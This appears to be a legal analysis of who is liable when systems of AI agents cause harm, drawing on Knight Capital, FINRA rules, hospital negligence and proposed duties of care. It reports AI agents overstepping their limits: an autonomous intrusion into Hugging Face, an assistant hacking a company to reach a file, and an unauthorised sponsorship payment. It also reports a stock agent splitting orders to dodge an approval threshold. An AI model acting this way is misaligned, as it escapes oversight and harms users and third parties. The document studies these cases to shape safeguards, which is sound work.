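In the UK, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intent to secure unauthorised access. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) finds no such intent in OpenAI's account of the incident and identifies a possible gap in the law where a company recklessly or negligently releases a dangerous system. Section 3 covers recklessness about impairing a computer, but only if the defendant knows that the act is unauthorised. The 2026 senior-manager rule does not fill this gap, because it makes a company liable only for an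 offence the manager has committed, and a manager without the required intent or knowledge has not committed one.

Mishcon de Reya expects the next company in this position to find it harder to claim it could not have foreseen the consequences. That would help prove recklessness, but it would not by itself show that the company intended its agents to break in.

### Why one company cannot form a cartel with itself

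Some crimes also require more than one participant. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US rule against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under this section. They have the same economic interests, so an agreement between them does not bring together independent competitors. The same reasoning applies to employees of one company.

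Suppose a retail group owns two chains, and each chain's pricing agent learns to follow the other's price increases. Mukherjee and Chang cite experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to charge above competitive prices without communicating. If the chains had separate owners, customers could at least look for evidence of an agreement. Because one group owns both, it has no one to conspire with. EU law has a similar rule for companies that form a single economic unit.

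Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers a single company that monopolises a market or attempts to. It will not help most of these customers, because the retail group may have no monopoly, and charging high prices is not unlawful in itself. However, the agents have not helped the group avoid a rule that would otherwise apply, because its managers could lawfully have set the same prices for both chains themselves.

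The *Copperweld* protection depends on who owns the businesses. If one software company operates pricing agents for 50 independent hotels, those hotels still have separate interests, so *Copperweld* would not protect an agreement among them to let the agents raise prices together.

### What directors must watch

Company directors have a separate duty to oversee the business. The leading cases come from Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. *In re Caremark* (1996) said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to them. Directors are not personally liable for ordinary carelessness in this oversight, but later cases made clear that they can be if they utterly fail to set up such a system or consciously ignore the one they have.

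In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued over a listeria outbreak that was linked to Blue Bell ice cream and killed three people. Delaware's Supreme Court let the claim proceed because the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. The board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss the subject. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board's minutes did not show that managers had shared those reports with the directors.

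The decision matters for companies whose staff notice a problem with their agents but do not tell the people in charge. Directors who were never warned can deny that they knew about the problem, but the fact that no warning reached them may be evidence that they set up no proper reporting system. The safety of medicines is as central to a pharmacy group as food safety is to an ice cream maker. If agents fill most of the group's prescriptions and the board has no way of hearing about dosing errors, its directors could face a claim like the one in *Marchand*.

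OpenAI's directors would probably be in a stronger position. The company had monitoring tools, incident responders and a board-level safety committee, so a shareholder could hardly argue that it had no oversight system. The shareholder would have to show that directors consciously ignored warnings, and the known warnings did not reach even the leaders of the incident response. Damages from a successful claim would normally go to the company, so neither Hugging Face nor an injured patient would receive the money.

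## Where does the law already impose a duty over a whole system?

American stockbrokers must control the combined effect of their trading programs, and in many states hospitals owe patients a duty of their own to organise care safely. In both fields, an organisation can be liable even if nobody proves that a particular employee was careless. European scholars have drafted a broader model rule that would cover almost any business, but no court has to apply it.

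### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Knight Capital Americas was a broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

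The orders came from a program called SMARS, which took each customer's "parent" order and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to the exchanges. An old feature of SMARS, Power Peg, used a counter to stop the child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

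In July 2012 Knight installed new code so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to replace the old code on all eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag switched on Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded these parent orders as complete, but this information never reached SMARS.

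Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume.

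Staff had a chance to prevent this. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

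A technician made a plain mistake by missing one server, so this was not a pure interaction failure. But the mistake did so much damage only because Knight had also kept the old code, reused its flag and moved its counter. As in the pharmacy case, one part of the system contained information that another part needed.

### What the Market Access Rule required

The SEC had adopted a rule for this kind of risk in November 2010. The version in force when Knight failed, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), required brokers with direct access to an exchange to have documented controls and procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access.

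The controls must reject any order that would push the combined orders of a customer or the broker over a credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders whose price or size looks wrong, whether singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep control of the financial controls itself, review the whole arrangement at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify that the arrangement complies.

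Knight had controls at earlier stages, but the SEC found no adequate check at the point where orders left SMARS for the market. For example, nothing compared the orders going out with those that had come in. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop further orders. Knight's main monitoring tool depended on people watching a screen that did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

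Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, a different Knight system had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but never asked whether its other systems could send wrong orders. OpenAI's fixes in early July 2026 were similarly narrow, because they left its agents able to cooperate.

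The SEC did not have to show that anyone at Knight meant to break the rule. It called the violation wilful, but in securities law "wilful" means only that the person with the duty knew what they were doing. It also dated the violation from July 2011, so Knight was in breach for more than a year before the disaster.

The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule. That was about 2.6% of what Knight had already lost on the trades. Knight also had to pay for an independent consultant to review its controls.

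SEC staff later explained how the rule applies to software from several suppliers, in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). A broker may use controls that another company built, but it may not rely only on what the supplier says about them. If it uses several control systems, it must coordinate them. If any electronic system helps to execute a trade, the broker must automate the pre-trade checks, so approval by a person is not enough. These answers are the staff's views and do not bind the courts.

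Under a similar rule, a pharmacy group could hardly defend itself by saying that each of the three agents it bought had met its specification. It would have to show that it had itself tested how the agents worked together, and that it ran its own automatic check before each parcel left.

### When a firm's programs trade with each other

Another trading rule deals directly with interaction between a firm's own programs. Suppose one program offers 1,000 shares for sale and another program at the same firm buys them. The shares still have the same owner, but the public record shows a trade. If this happens often, other investors may think the stock is more popular than it is.

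Self-trading to mislead the market is a "wash sale", which American law already prohibits. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body for brokers that the SEC supervises, wanted to change its rules to cover accidental self-trades too. According to the SEC's order approving the change, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.* (2014), FINRA had found that self-trades sometimes made up more than 5% of a stock's volume in a day. It also believed that firms would tolerate them rather than pay to prevent them.

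Since August 2014, supplementary material .02 to FINRA's *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations* has required firms to have procedures reasonably designed to review their trading for patterns of self-trades and to prevent them. The duty covers trades from a single algorithm or trading desk, or from related ones. An isolated self-trade is not a breach if the firm's procedures are sound. Self-trades between unrelated algorithms generally count as genuine, though FINRA warns that frequent ones may raise suspicion that they were intentional.

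FINRA presumes that algorithms are related if they belong to the same smallest unit within a firm's system of internal controls. It explains in *Regulatory Notice 14-28* (2014) that programs in one unit will usually be allowed to communicate or will have the same supervisors. A firm can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that effective information barriers separate the algorithms or that different people supervise them.

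A futures industry group objected that firms set up these units for reasons that have nothing to do with whether their trading strategies are related. It also asked how much self-trading makes a pattern. FINRA refused to name a figure, because firms could then trade with themselves freely up to that level. The SEC accepted both the presumption and the lack of a threshold.

Of all existing rules, this one comes closest to a duty over interaction failures. The firm must look for the combined effect of orders, even if each order is lawful and no trader intended that effect. Antitrust law has no such rule for the retail group whose two pricing agents follow each other's price increases, because a company cannot form a cartel with itself.

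FINRA's test of relatedness would need some adjustment for AI agents. It is based mainly on communication and supervision, so it could fail to treat five fraud-detection agents as related if they never exchange messages but share one model and its blind spots. A trading firm can reduce its obligations by keeping its algorithms apart, but separation isn't always safer. The pharmacy's patient was hurt because two agents shared too little information.

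### FINRA's guidance on AI agents

Rules on trading software also apply to AI agents. The SEC's staff says in its answers that the Market Access Rule covers every order, whether a trader or a computer enters it. In *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, FINRA says its rules are meant to be technology-neutral. Rule 3110, for example, requires each firm to have a reasonably designed system of supervision, whatever tools it uses.

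That chapter lists several risks of agents, such as acting beyond their authority and reasoning in so many steps that nobody can trace the result. It suggests that firms consider how to track and restrict an agent's actions and where to place human oversight.

FINRA published its 2027 report on 7 December 2026. According to Almazora (2026) in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, 25% of member firms report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA warns that agents may act outside their intended scope and compound hallucinated errors, much as the manufacturer's purchasing agent acted on a misread "10.5K". Its suggested safeguards include narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. It also suggests keeping agents out of systems for trading, payments and changes to customer accounts.

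The last suggestion conflicts with what some firms want to do. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post by Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, lists the kinds of agent that firms are beginning to explore, including agents that execute trades. The post says it creates no new legal requirements. A firm that lets an agent trade is therefore not in breach just for ignoring the suggestion, but it would still have to meet the Market Access Rule.

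Law360 reported that in June 2026 Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked SEC Chairman Paul Atkins for the agency's view of agent-based trading on retail platforms, including brokers' responsibilities and AI developers' accountability. FINRA's suggestions mostly concern what a single agent may do. A firm with 20 agents would have to work out how to supervise them as a group, although the self-trade rule offers a starting point.

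### A hospital's own negligence

Courts faced a similar problem with hospitals. Many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors, so the hospital is often not vicariously liable for their mistakes. Courts responded by recognising a duty that the hospital itself owes to patients, under the doctrine of corporate negligence.

The doctrine goes back to *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). Dorrence Darling, a college student, broke his leg, and a doctor at the hospital put it in a cast that was too tight. His toes turned dark and cold, much of the tissue died, and surgeons amputated the leg below the knee. The doctor settled for $40,000 before trial. A jury then awarded $150,000 against the hospital, the judge subtracted the settlement, and the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld the judgment.

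In Darling's case, the hospital argued that it only had to match other hospitals in the area. The court let the jury also consider state licensing regulations, accreditation standards and the hospital's own bylaws as evidence of proper care. Shain and Southwick, in *State Licensing Regulations and Hospital Liability*, thought that the decision made licensing regulations more significant. But the jury could also have blamed the nurses for not checking the circulation in Darling's leg often enough, so the case does not prove that a hospital can be liable when all its staff were careful.

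Pennsylvania went further in 1991, when Justice Zappala's opinion in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* adopted corporate liability for hospitals. An ambulance had taken Linda Thompson to Nason Hospital in 1978 after her car collided with a school bus. Her husband told the staff that she took a blood thinner, according to Quimbee's *Thompson v. Nason Hospital*. She turned out to have a large bleed in her brain and lost the use of her left side. The trial judge ended her claim against the hospital before it reached a jury, but Zappala's ruling let it go ahead.

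The court named four duties of a hospital:

- to use reasonable care in keeping its facilities and equipment safe and adequate
- to select and retain only competent doctors
- to oversee everyone who practises medicine within its walls
- to adopt and enforce adequate rules and policies for patient care.

The hospital cannot delegate these duties. Unlike vicarious liability, the doctrine does not require the patient to prove that any individual doctor or nurse was negligent, as the National Law Review points out.

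An AI agent fits best under the duties on equipment and on rules, because software is not a person who practises medicine. The pharmacy's patient could argue that a careful organisation would have had a rule requiring a trial order before connecting two agents. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Scampone v. Highland Park Care Center* (2012) that nursing homes are not automatically exempt from corporate negligence, but it is less certain that a court would extend the doctrine to a pharmacy group.

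### What the hospital must have known

*Thompson* also limits the claim. The patient must show that the hospital had "actual or constructive knowledge" of the defect or procedure that led to the injury. Constructive knowledge means the hospital should have known. An opinion published by the Pennsylvania Courts in 2023 repeats this requirement. The hospital's negligence must also have been a substantial factor in causing the injury, and the patient normally needs an expert to prove both the negligence and its effect.

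The case behind that opinion shows how much the knowledge requirement matters. A patient died in August 2013 after treatment at Wilkes-Barre General Hospital and transfer to another hospital. The trial judge dismissed the corporate negligence claim before it reached the jury. The jury then found that neither the hospital's nurse nor the outside medical staff had been negligent, according to Bordas & Bordas' *Superior Court Reaffirms That Corporate Negligence Contemplates a Kind of Systemic Negligence*.

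On appeal, the family argued that emergency staff knew his condition was getting worse and failed to act. According to the Rieders Travis website, the hospital replied that there was no evidence it had known of a defect in its procedures. The appeal court upheld the dismissal. Judge Kunselman dissented and would have let a jury decide (*Dissenting Opinion*, 2023).

The family faces a difficulty similar to that of a prosecutor who has to combine what different employees know. Staff may know everything about one patient while nobody in charge knows that the hospital's procedures are unsafe. The law firm Burns White says lawyers still dispute what counts as a hospital's knowledge.

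The pharmacy's patient would have a better argument on this point. Nobody at the group knew that the dosing agent ignored substitutions, but one trial order would have revealed it. In *Rauch v. Mike-Mayer* (2001), a Pennsylvania appeals court said that a hospital has constructive notice if it lacked actual notice only because it failed to supervise. By the same reasoning, a deployer that never tested its agents together could not use its ignorance as a defense. The argument is weaker for a failure that ordinary testing would probably have missed, such as the power-grid agents' misunderstanding of "stable".

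### A European model that shifts the burden of proof

Article 4:202 of the Principles of European Tort Law, which a group of scholars published in 2005, covers anyone who runs a lasting business and uses helpers or technical equipment. They are liable for harm caused by a defect in the business or its output, unless they prove that they met the required standard of conduct. A defect is a departure from the standards that people can reasonably expect of the business, its products or its services.

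The pharmacy's patient would only have to prove that a wrong label falls below the standard people can expect of a pharmacy and that it caused the overdose. The patient would not have to find out which agent failed, what the group knew, or which test it should have run. The group could still win by proving that it had taken proper care in choosing, connecting and monitoring the agents, so this is not strict liability.

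Article 4:202 mainly affects cases where nobody can establish what a careful company would have done. The victim loses such a case under the ordinary test of breach, but the business loses it under the article. This encourages companies to test their systems and keep the results. The best objection to the article is that a business might have to pay even though it had done everything then known to be useful.

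Article 4:202 is not in force anywhere. Germany has a partial equivalent in section 831 of its Civil Code, which makes an employer pay for harm that a helper unlawfully causes at work unless the employer proves it chose and supervised the helper carefully. But the helper must be a person, so the section does not directly cover software.

### How the duties compare

| | Market Access Rule | Self-trade rule | Hospital corporate negligence | Article 4:202 |
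|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Brokers with direct access to an exchange | FINRA's member firms | Hospitals, in states that recognise the doctrine | Lasting businesses that use helpers or technical equipment |
| What the other side must prove | Inadequate controls, reviews or records, even if nobody lost money | Inadequate procedures against patterns of self-trades | Breach of a duty, the hospital's knowledge, and the link to the injury | A defect in the business or its output that caused the harm |
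| What counts as compliance | Reasonably designed controls, regular reviews and yearly certification | Reasonably designed procedures to find and prevent patterns | Reasonable care in the four areas | Proof by the business that it met the required standard |
| Who enforces it | The SEC and FINRA | FINRA | Injured patients | Injured people, if a country adopted it |

The trading rules allow a regulator to act before anyone is harmed, but they do little for victims afterwards. Some investors got worse prices because of Knight's orders, and the Market Access Rule does not expressly give them a right to sue. Hospital patients can recover their losses, but only after an injury and usually a long lawsuit. The Wilkes-Barre patient died in 2013, and the appeal court did not rule until December 2023.

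### What would work for AI agents

Of the trading controls, a limit on the combined total would be the easiest to apply to AI agents. In the earlier retail example, the stock agent avoided a $10,000 approval threshold by splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999. A cap on the agents' total daily spending would catch this, but a rule for single orders would not. Companies could also cap the number of messages, payments or login attempts from a group of agents.

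A check just before anything leaves the system would also work for AI agents. Knight needed one before orders reached the market, and the pharmacy needed one before parcels reached patients. Such a check can work even if nobody understands why the agents went wrong. It is less useful where agents have many routes out of the system, as those in OpenAI's test did, because the deployer has to find and guard every route.

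Certification by a chief executive makes a named person answer for the whole system, which may help when knowledge is spread among staff. However, it can become a formality. Five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, because of a drafting error he did not notice. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements for him.

The risks of trading are narrower and easier to measure than those of most uses of agents. Every order has a price, a size and a value in dollars, so a program can instantly compare it with a limit. The dose on a label is nearly as easy to check. But no numerical check would have shown the power company that two of its agents understood "stable" differently. Brokers also need a licence, and regulators can inspect them at any time, whereas a retailer can connect 20 agents without telling anybody.

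Under corporate negligence, a court can ask whether a hospital's rules were adequate for almost any danger, whether or not the risk can be measured. This works partly because a jury can compare the hospital's conduct with licensing regulations, accreditation standards and decades of shared practice. Companies that combine AI agents have few such benchmarks so far, and duties drafted specifically for agents are an attempt to provide them. FINRA's suggestions could come to serve a similar purpose for brokers, since a court may treat a regulator's advice as evidence of what a careful firm does, even if it is not binding.

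## What duty of care has been proposed for systems of AI agents?

The main proposals would have companies record what their agents pass to one another, test the agents as a group and keep a way to stop them. None of the proposals is binding, and most concern either a single agent or agents from several companies. A deployer that controls every agent could take nearly all the proposed measures on its own authority, so it has fewer excuses for omitting them.

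### Logged handoffs and a presumption

In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan describes a chain in which company X's agent hands work to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's agent. No person chose that combination of agents. Without a record of what passed between them, a victim can hardly show which one caused the harm.

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log of every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, which developer built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity traceable to its developer. These rules would help victims prove their case, but a company could comply with them while combining its agents badly.

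Srinivasan leaves open how courts should divide the loss. Legislators could choose joint and several liability, shares based on fault, or a presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise.

When one company deploys all the agents, logging is easier because that company controls every handoff, and identity matters less because the victim already knows whom to sue. But the presumption could fall on the wrong company. If the pharmacy group bought a coordinating agent and connected it to a dosing agent that ignored substitutions, the presumption would apply to the coordinating agent's vendor, even though the group chose the combination. For a single deployer, it would make more sense to presume that whoever connected the agents is responsible.

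### Singapore's framework and legal paper

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It recommends that they limit what each agent can access, decide who is responsible within the organisation and at its vendors, test agents before launch, and then release them gradually while monitoring them. It also recommends that people approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and that the organisation regularly audit whether this approval process still works.

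The version published in May 2026 added coverage of risks that arise between agents. It also recommended controls on changes to a system, because a small change to a complex system can have a large effect. For example, a pharmacy group would need such controls if an update let its stock agent substitute different strengths of a medicine for the first time. Victims cannot sue under the framework itself, but like FINRA's suggestions, it could serve as evidence of reasonable care.

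IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) is about compensation. It reports the discussions of a working group of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Most of the group thought existing contract and negligence law could handle many cases.

The group started with what each company controls when deciding what care it owes. A model developer might have to test for general risks and disclose the model's limits. A deployer knows the particular use, so it might have to add safeguards for that use, and choosing an unsuitable use could itself be careless. The group discussed only a single agent, but the same reasoning puts most of the burden on the pharmacy group, which controlled the connections, the permissions and the monitoring.

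In the group's hypothetical case, a woman tells her AI assistant to book a popular class at midnight. The assistant cannot open the file with her details, so it hacks the company that stores the file. The group accepted that this could happen even if everyone had taken reasonable care, but disagreed about who should pay. Under one option, a chosen company would compensate victims first and then recover the money from the other companies. Critics objected that strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike. Others replied that even careful companies release agents knowing that they are unpredictable.

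Singapore's courts also require a close enough relationship between the parties before they recognise a duty of care. The working group worried that a duty to everyone an agent might harm would be a duty to the whole world. That worry applies to a stranger such as Hugging Face, but not to a pharmacy's own patient.

### Controls for a single organisation

The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues for the Australian government has a chapter on systems that one organisation governs. The chapter lists possible controls without prescribing any, because the right choice depends on the possible harm and the cost. It therefore doesn't define a duty of care, but a victim could use it to show which precautions were available.

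One of the most useful measures is the structured handoff, in which agents exchange forms with set fields instead of free text. In the report's example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as a plain sentence. The booking agent treats the traveller as an executive based at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the booking agent would have found the departure airport field blank and asked for the missing information.

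Reid and colleagues also suggest checking the final result against the user's original request, not just checking that each agent did its part. An agent that delegates work should pass on only the permissions the task needs. When a coordinating agent shuts down, the agents it started should shut down too.

The pharmacy group can use these controls even if its vendors run the agents on their own computers. If a patient orders medicine through a personal AI assistant, however, the system includes an agent the group does not govern.

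Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, would divide responsibility according to what each company can see. Model providers would document how their models are known to interact with others, and state where they have not tested this. The companies that build and deploy systems would be mainly responsible for testing them in their own setting. Nugteren is mostly concerned with agents from different providers. The pharmacy's three agents fit that description, even though one organisation runs them.

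Nugteren cites an experiment as evidence that parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Two models combined produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when each worked alone. But the experiment was about deliberate misuse, so it is weaker evidence about accidents.

### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes a standard of care for developers. Before a high-risk action, an agent would have to describe what it plans to do and get the user's approval. It would also have to show how uncertain its advice is and check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal. The developer or deployer, whichever controls the logging, would have to keep tamper-evident records. If the records were missing or selective, a court could draw conclusions against that company.

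A court would use the log to find the step where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the goal but not the payment, so the developer or deployer might be liable for letting the agent make such a commitment without asking him.

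Yao uses "interaction" to mean what happens between a person and an AI system, and writes very little in the article about groups of agents. None of the pharmacy's agents departed from its task, so searching the logs for a departure would reveal nothing. The approval rule would apply because sending medicine to a patient is a high-risk action. It would have prevented the overdose only if the approval screen had shown the new tablet's strength beside the original prescription and the pharmacist had noticed the difference.

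### A fund for harm that nobody can trace

In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner instead proposed a collective fund, paid for by the industry, to compensate victims when interconnected algorithms cause harm that nobody can trace to a particular program or company. Companies would have to contribute even if they had tested their systems carefully.

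Such a fund suits harm from many companies' agents better than harm from one company's agents. In the pharmacy case, it would spread the cost over companies that had nothing to do with the overdose, which could weaken the pharmacy group's reason to be careful. A fund would still help if the group were bankrupt, and Yao also thinks funds or compulsory insurance are better suited to that problem.

### What the duty could contain

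A court or legislature could use these proposals to create a duty to take reasonable care over how agents work together, in proportion to the harm the agents could do. The deployer would owe this duty because it combines the agents. The duty could have five parts.

**Testing the agents together.** Reid and colleagues suggest starting with a few agents in an isolated environment and gradually making the tests more realistic. Testers should also cause faults on purpose, such as late replies or corrupted messages. They need to repeat each test, because agents may act differently from the same starting point. In the pharmacy, one trial order with a double-strength tablet would have exposed the fault and prevented the overdose. The duty has to cover such unusual cases, because even a thousand routine orders would not have exposed the fault.

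**Limiting shared channels and permissions.** OpenAI's agents used a software service as a message board, and closing that channel would have made it harder for them to cooperate. In the pharmacy, fewer channels would not have helped, because the dosing agent already received too little information. A permission limit that required the stock agent to get a pharmacist's approval before changing a tablet's strength would have prevented the overdose. A structured handoff that blocked the label until the dosing agent had used the new strength would also have prevented it.

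**Watching the group's behaviour.** Some failures are visible only when several agents are monitored together. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in 2025 in which one agent invented a list of 93 contacts and another created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A monitor that showed which agent had created the file, and from what information, could have exposed the mistake early. In the pharmacy, message counts would have looked normal, but an automatic comparison of the tablet, the label and the original prescription before dispatch would have prevented the overdose.

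**Being able to stop the whole system** would not have saved the first patient, because nobody knew that anything was wrong. It could have protected later patients if stopping the system also held back parcels that were already packed. Someone must also have the authority to stop the system and know when to do so. OpenAI could have stopped its test in June 2026, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need.

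**Reviewing near misses.** Suppose a pharmacist had corrected a similar label a month earlier. The group would probably have found the fault in time if it had asked why the label was wrong instead of just printing another. If this was the first substitution, there was no near miss to review. Companies rarely publish such incidents, according to Reid and colleagues, so a deployer has to learn mainly from its own.

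### Objections to the duty

After an overdose, the test that would have caught the error looks obvious. A jury may forget how many other things could have gone wrong, and a deployer could face liability for every failure it did not imagine. Some members of Singapore's working group argued that everyone can foresee that agents will behave unpredictably, which makes this concern more serious.

A court can reduce the problem by looking at what the deployer did before the accident. A dated test plan that covered the known types of interaction failure would be good evidence of care, even if it missed the failure that happened. Such a plan could protect the power company in the earlier example, but the pharmacy group had no plan that covered substitutions.

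A second objection is that "reasonable care over a system" is too vague to follow. IMDA reports that the working group found it hard to say what level of safeguards is reasonable, and Reid and colleagues leave the choice to each deployer. Yao would require features that a court can look for in the code and logs, such as an approval step. This makes compliance easier to check, but a required feature can be present without preventing harm. It would be better to set a few minimum requirements, such as a test of the combined system and a working way to stop it, and leave the rest to a general standard of care. Negligence law already holds doctors and drivers to general standards, which courts make more precise case by case.

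Cost is a stronger objection for small deployers. A pharmacy that tries 12 unusual kinds of order 20 times each needs 240 trial orders. A company with 20 agents that ran as many trials for each of its 190 pairs of agents would need 45,600, and it could still miss failures that involve three agents. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that testing can become prohibitively expensive and that simplified tests may not reflect real use.

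But a small company does not have to use 20 agents. Reid and colleagues advise deployers to consider whether a fixed sequence of steps would work instead. A small pharmacy could also buy a set of agents that a vendor has already tested together, or require a pharmacist to approve every change of strength. The duty should be lighter where the possible harm is minor, but not just because the deployer is small, since the patient's injury is the same.

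Finally, a duty can become a formality, as certification did at Knight Capital. Yao admits that users may come to approve whatever appears on the screen out of habit. Requiring more documents could make this worse, because a company might spend its effort on proving compliance.

The best reply is to measure whether the safeguards work. Reid and colleagues propose putting known errors into the work people review and counting how many they catch. If a pharmacist approves 20 of 50 deliberately wrong labels, the group learns that the pharmacist's approval is not a reliable safeguard. They also suggest limiting how much each person has to review. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule the agents and how quickly they respond.

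### Colorado's withdrawn duty

In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis approved a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original law took effect, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* repeals and re-enacts the part of the state's code that contained the duty of reasonable care, and the new obligations for developers and deployers do not include it. Holland & Knight (2026) also says the duty was eliminated entirely. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the state dropped mandatory risk management programmes and impact assessments as well.

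From 1 January 2027, deployers in Colorado must tell people when certain automated systems will influence important decisions about them, such as those about jobs, loans and health care. After an unfavourable decision, deployers must explain the system's role within 30 days and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. They must also keep records for at least three years. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It also reports that critics had said the old act's duties would stifle innovation.

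Losing the old duty makes little direct difference to the pharmacy's patient, because that duty covered discrimination and not wrong doses. Ordinary negligence law still applies. The loss of the risk management programme matters more, because it would have been a natural place to require companies to test their agents together.

The new law also does little to make vendors ask how customers combine their products. A company that makes a component for a covered system normally counts as a developer and must document the component's limits, but it doesn't count as one if someone integrates the component without the company's actual knowledge. A vendor may therefore have fewer obligations if it doesn't know which other agents its customers use.

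### Federal pressure on state laws

Colorado also faced outside pressure. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, a federal lawsuit challenged the original law, and the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it while the replacement was pending. President Trump had also issued an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for federal legislation to override many of them.

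An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override one, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Steptoe's June 2026 tracker listed no enacted federal law that overrides state AI rules in general.

If Congress acts, the negligence claim of the pharmacy's patient will depend on the law's wording. A federal law that overrode only state statutes about AI would not affect ordinary negligence claims, though it might remove California's ban on defendants blaming an AI's autonomy. A law that overrode every state rule as applied to AI could also eliminate the patient's negligence claim, unless Congress replaced it with a federal one.

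### Moves towards more responsibility

Yao notes that California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to have safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The law would apply to a company like OpenAI but not to a pharmacy that rents its agents.

Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 could matter more for groups of agents. They set out which systems count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Nugteren explains that the Commission would assess several modules as one system if together they influence a high-risk decision, and would do the same for agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A deployer could not avoid the rules by dividing the work among agents that each look harmless. But the guidelines would not make a group of agents high-risk just because its members interact, so a retailer's stock and cash agents would normally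 remain outside the high-risk rules, however badly they worked together.

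## What can the records of a multi-agent failure show?

Good records can show what each agent received, what it produced and in what order. They are much weaker proof that a particular agent caused the harm. The pharmacy's patient often doesn't need that proof, but the pharmacy group may need it to recover money from its vendors.

### What a trace contains

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly complete trace of a run. It includes the task, the agents' instructions and tools, and the system's design and code. It also includes, for each step, the agent's name, everything the agent received, what it produced, and the raw record of any tool it used.

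Many logs record only the agents' outputs. Chen and colleagues examined 184 failures from such logs and found that developers could not reliably explain at least 21% of them. They then collected 220 failures with full traces and used an AI investigator, with access to the correct answer to each task, to find the cause. It identified the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. When the researchers removed the agents' inputs from the traces, these figures fell to 56% and 19%.

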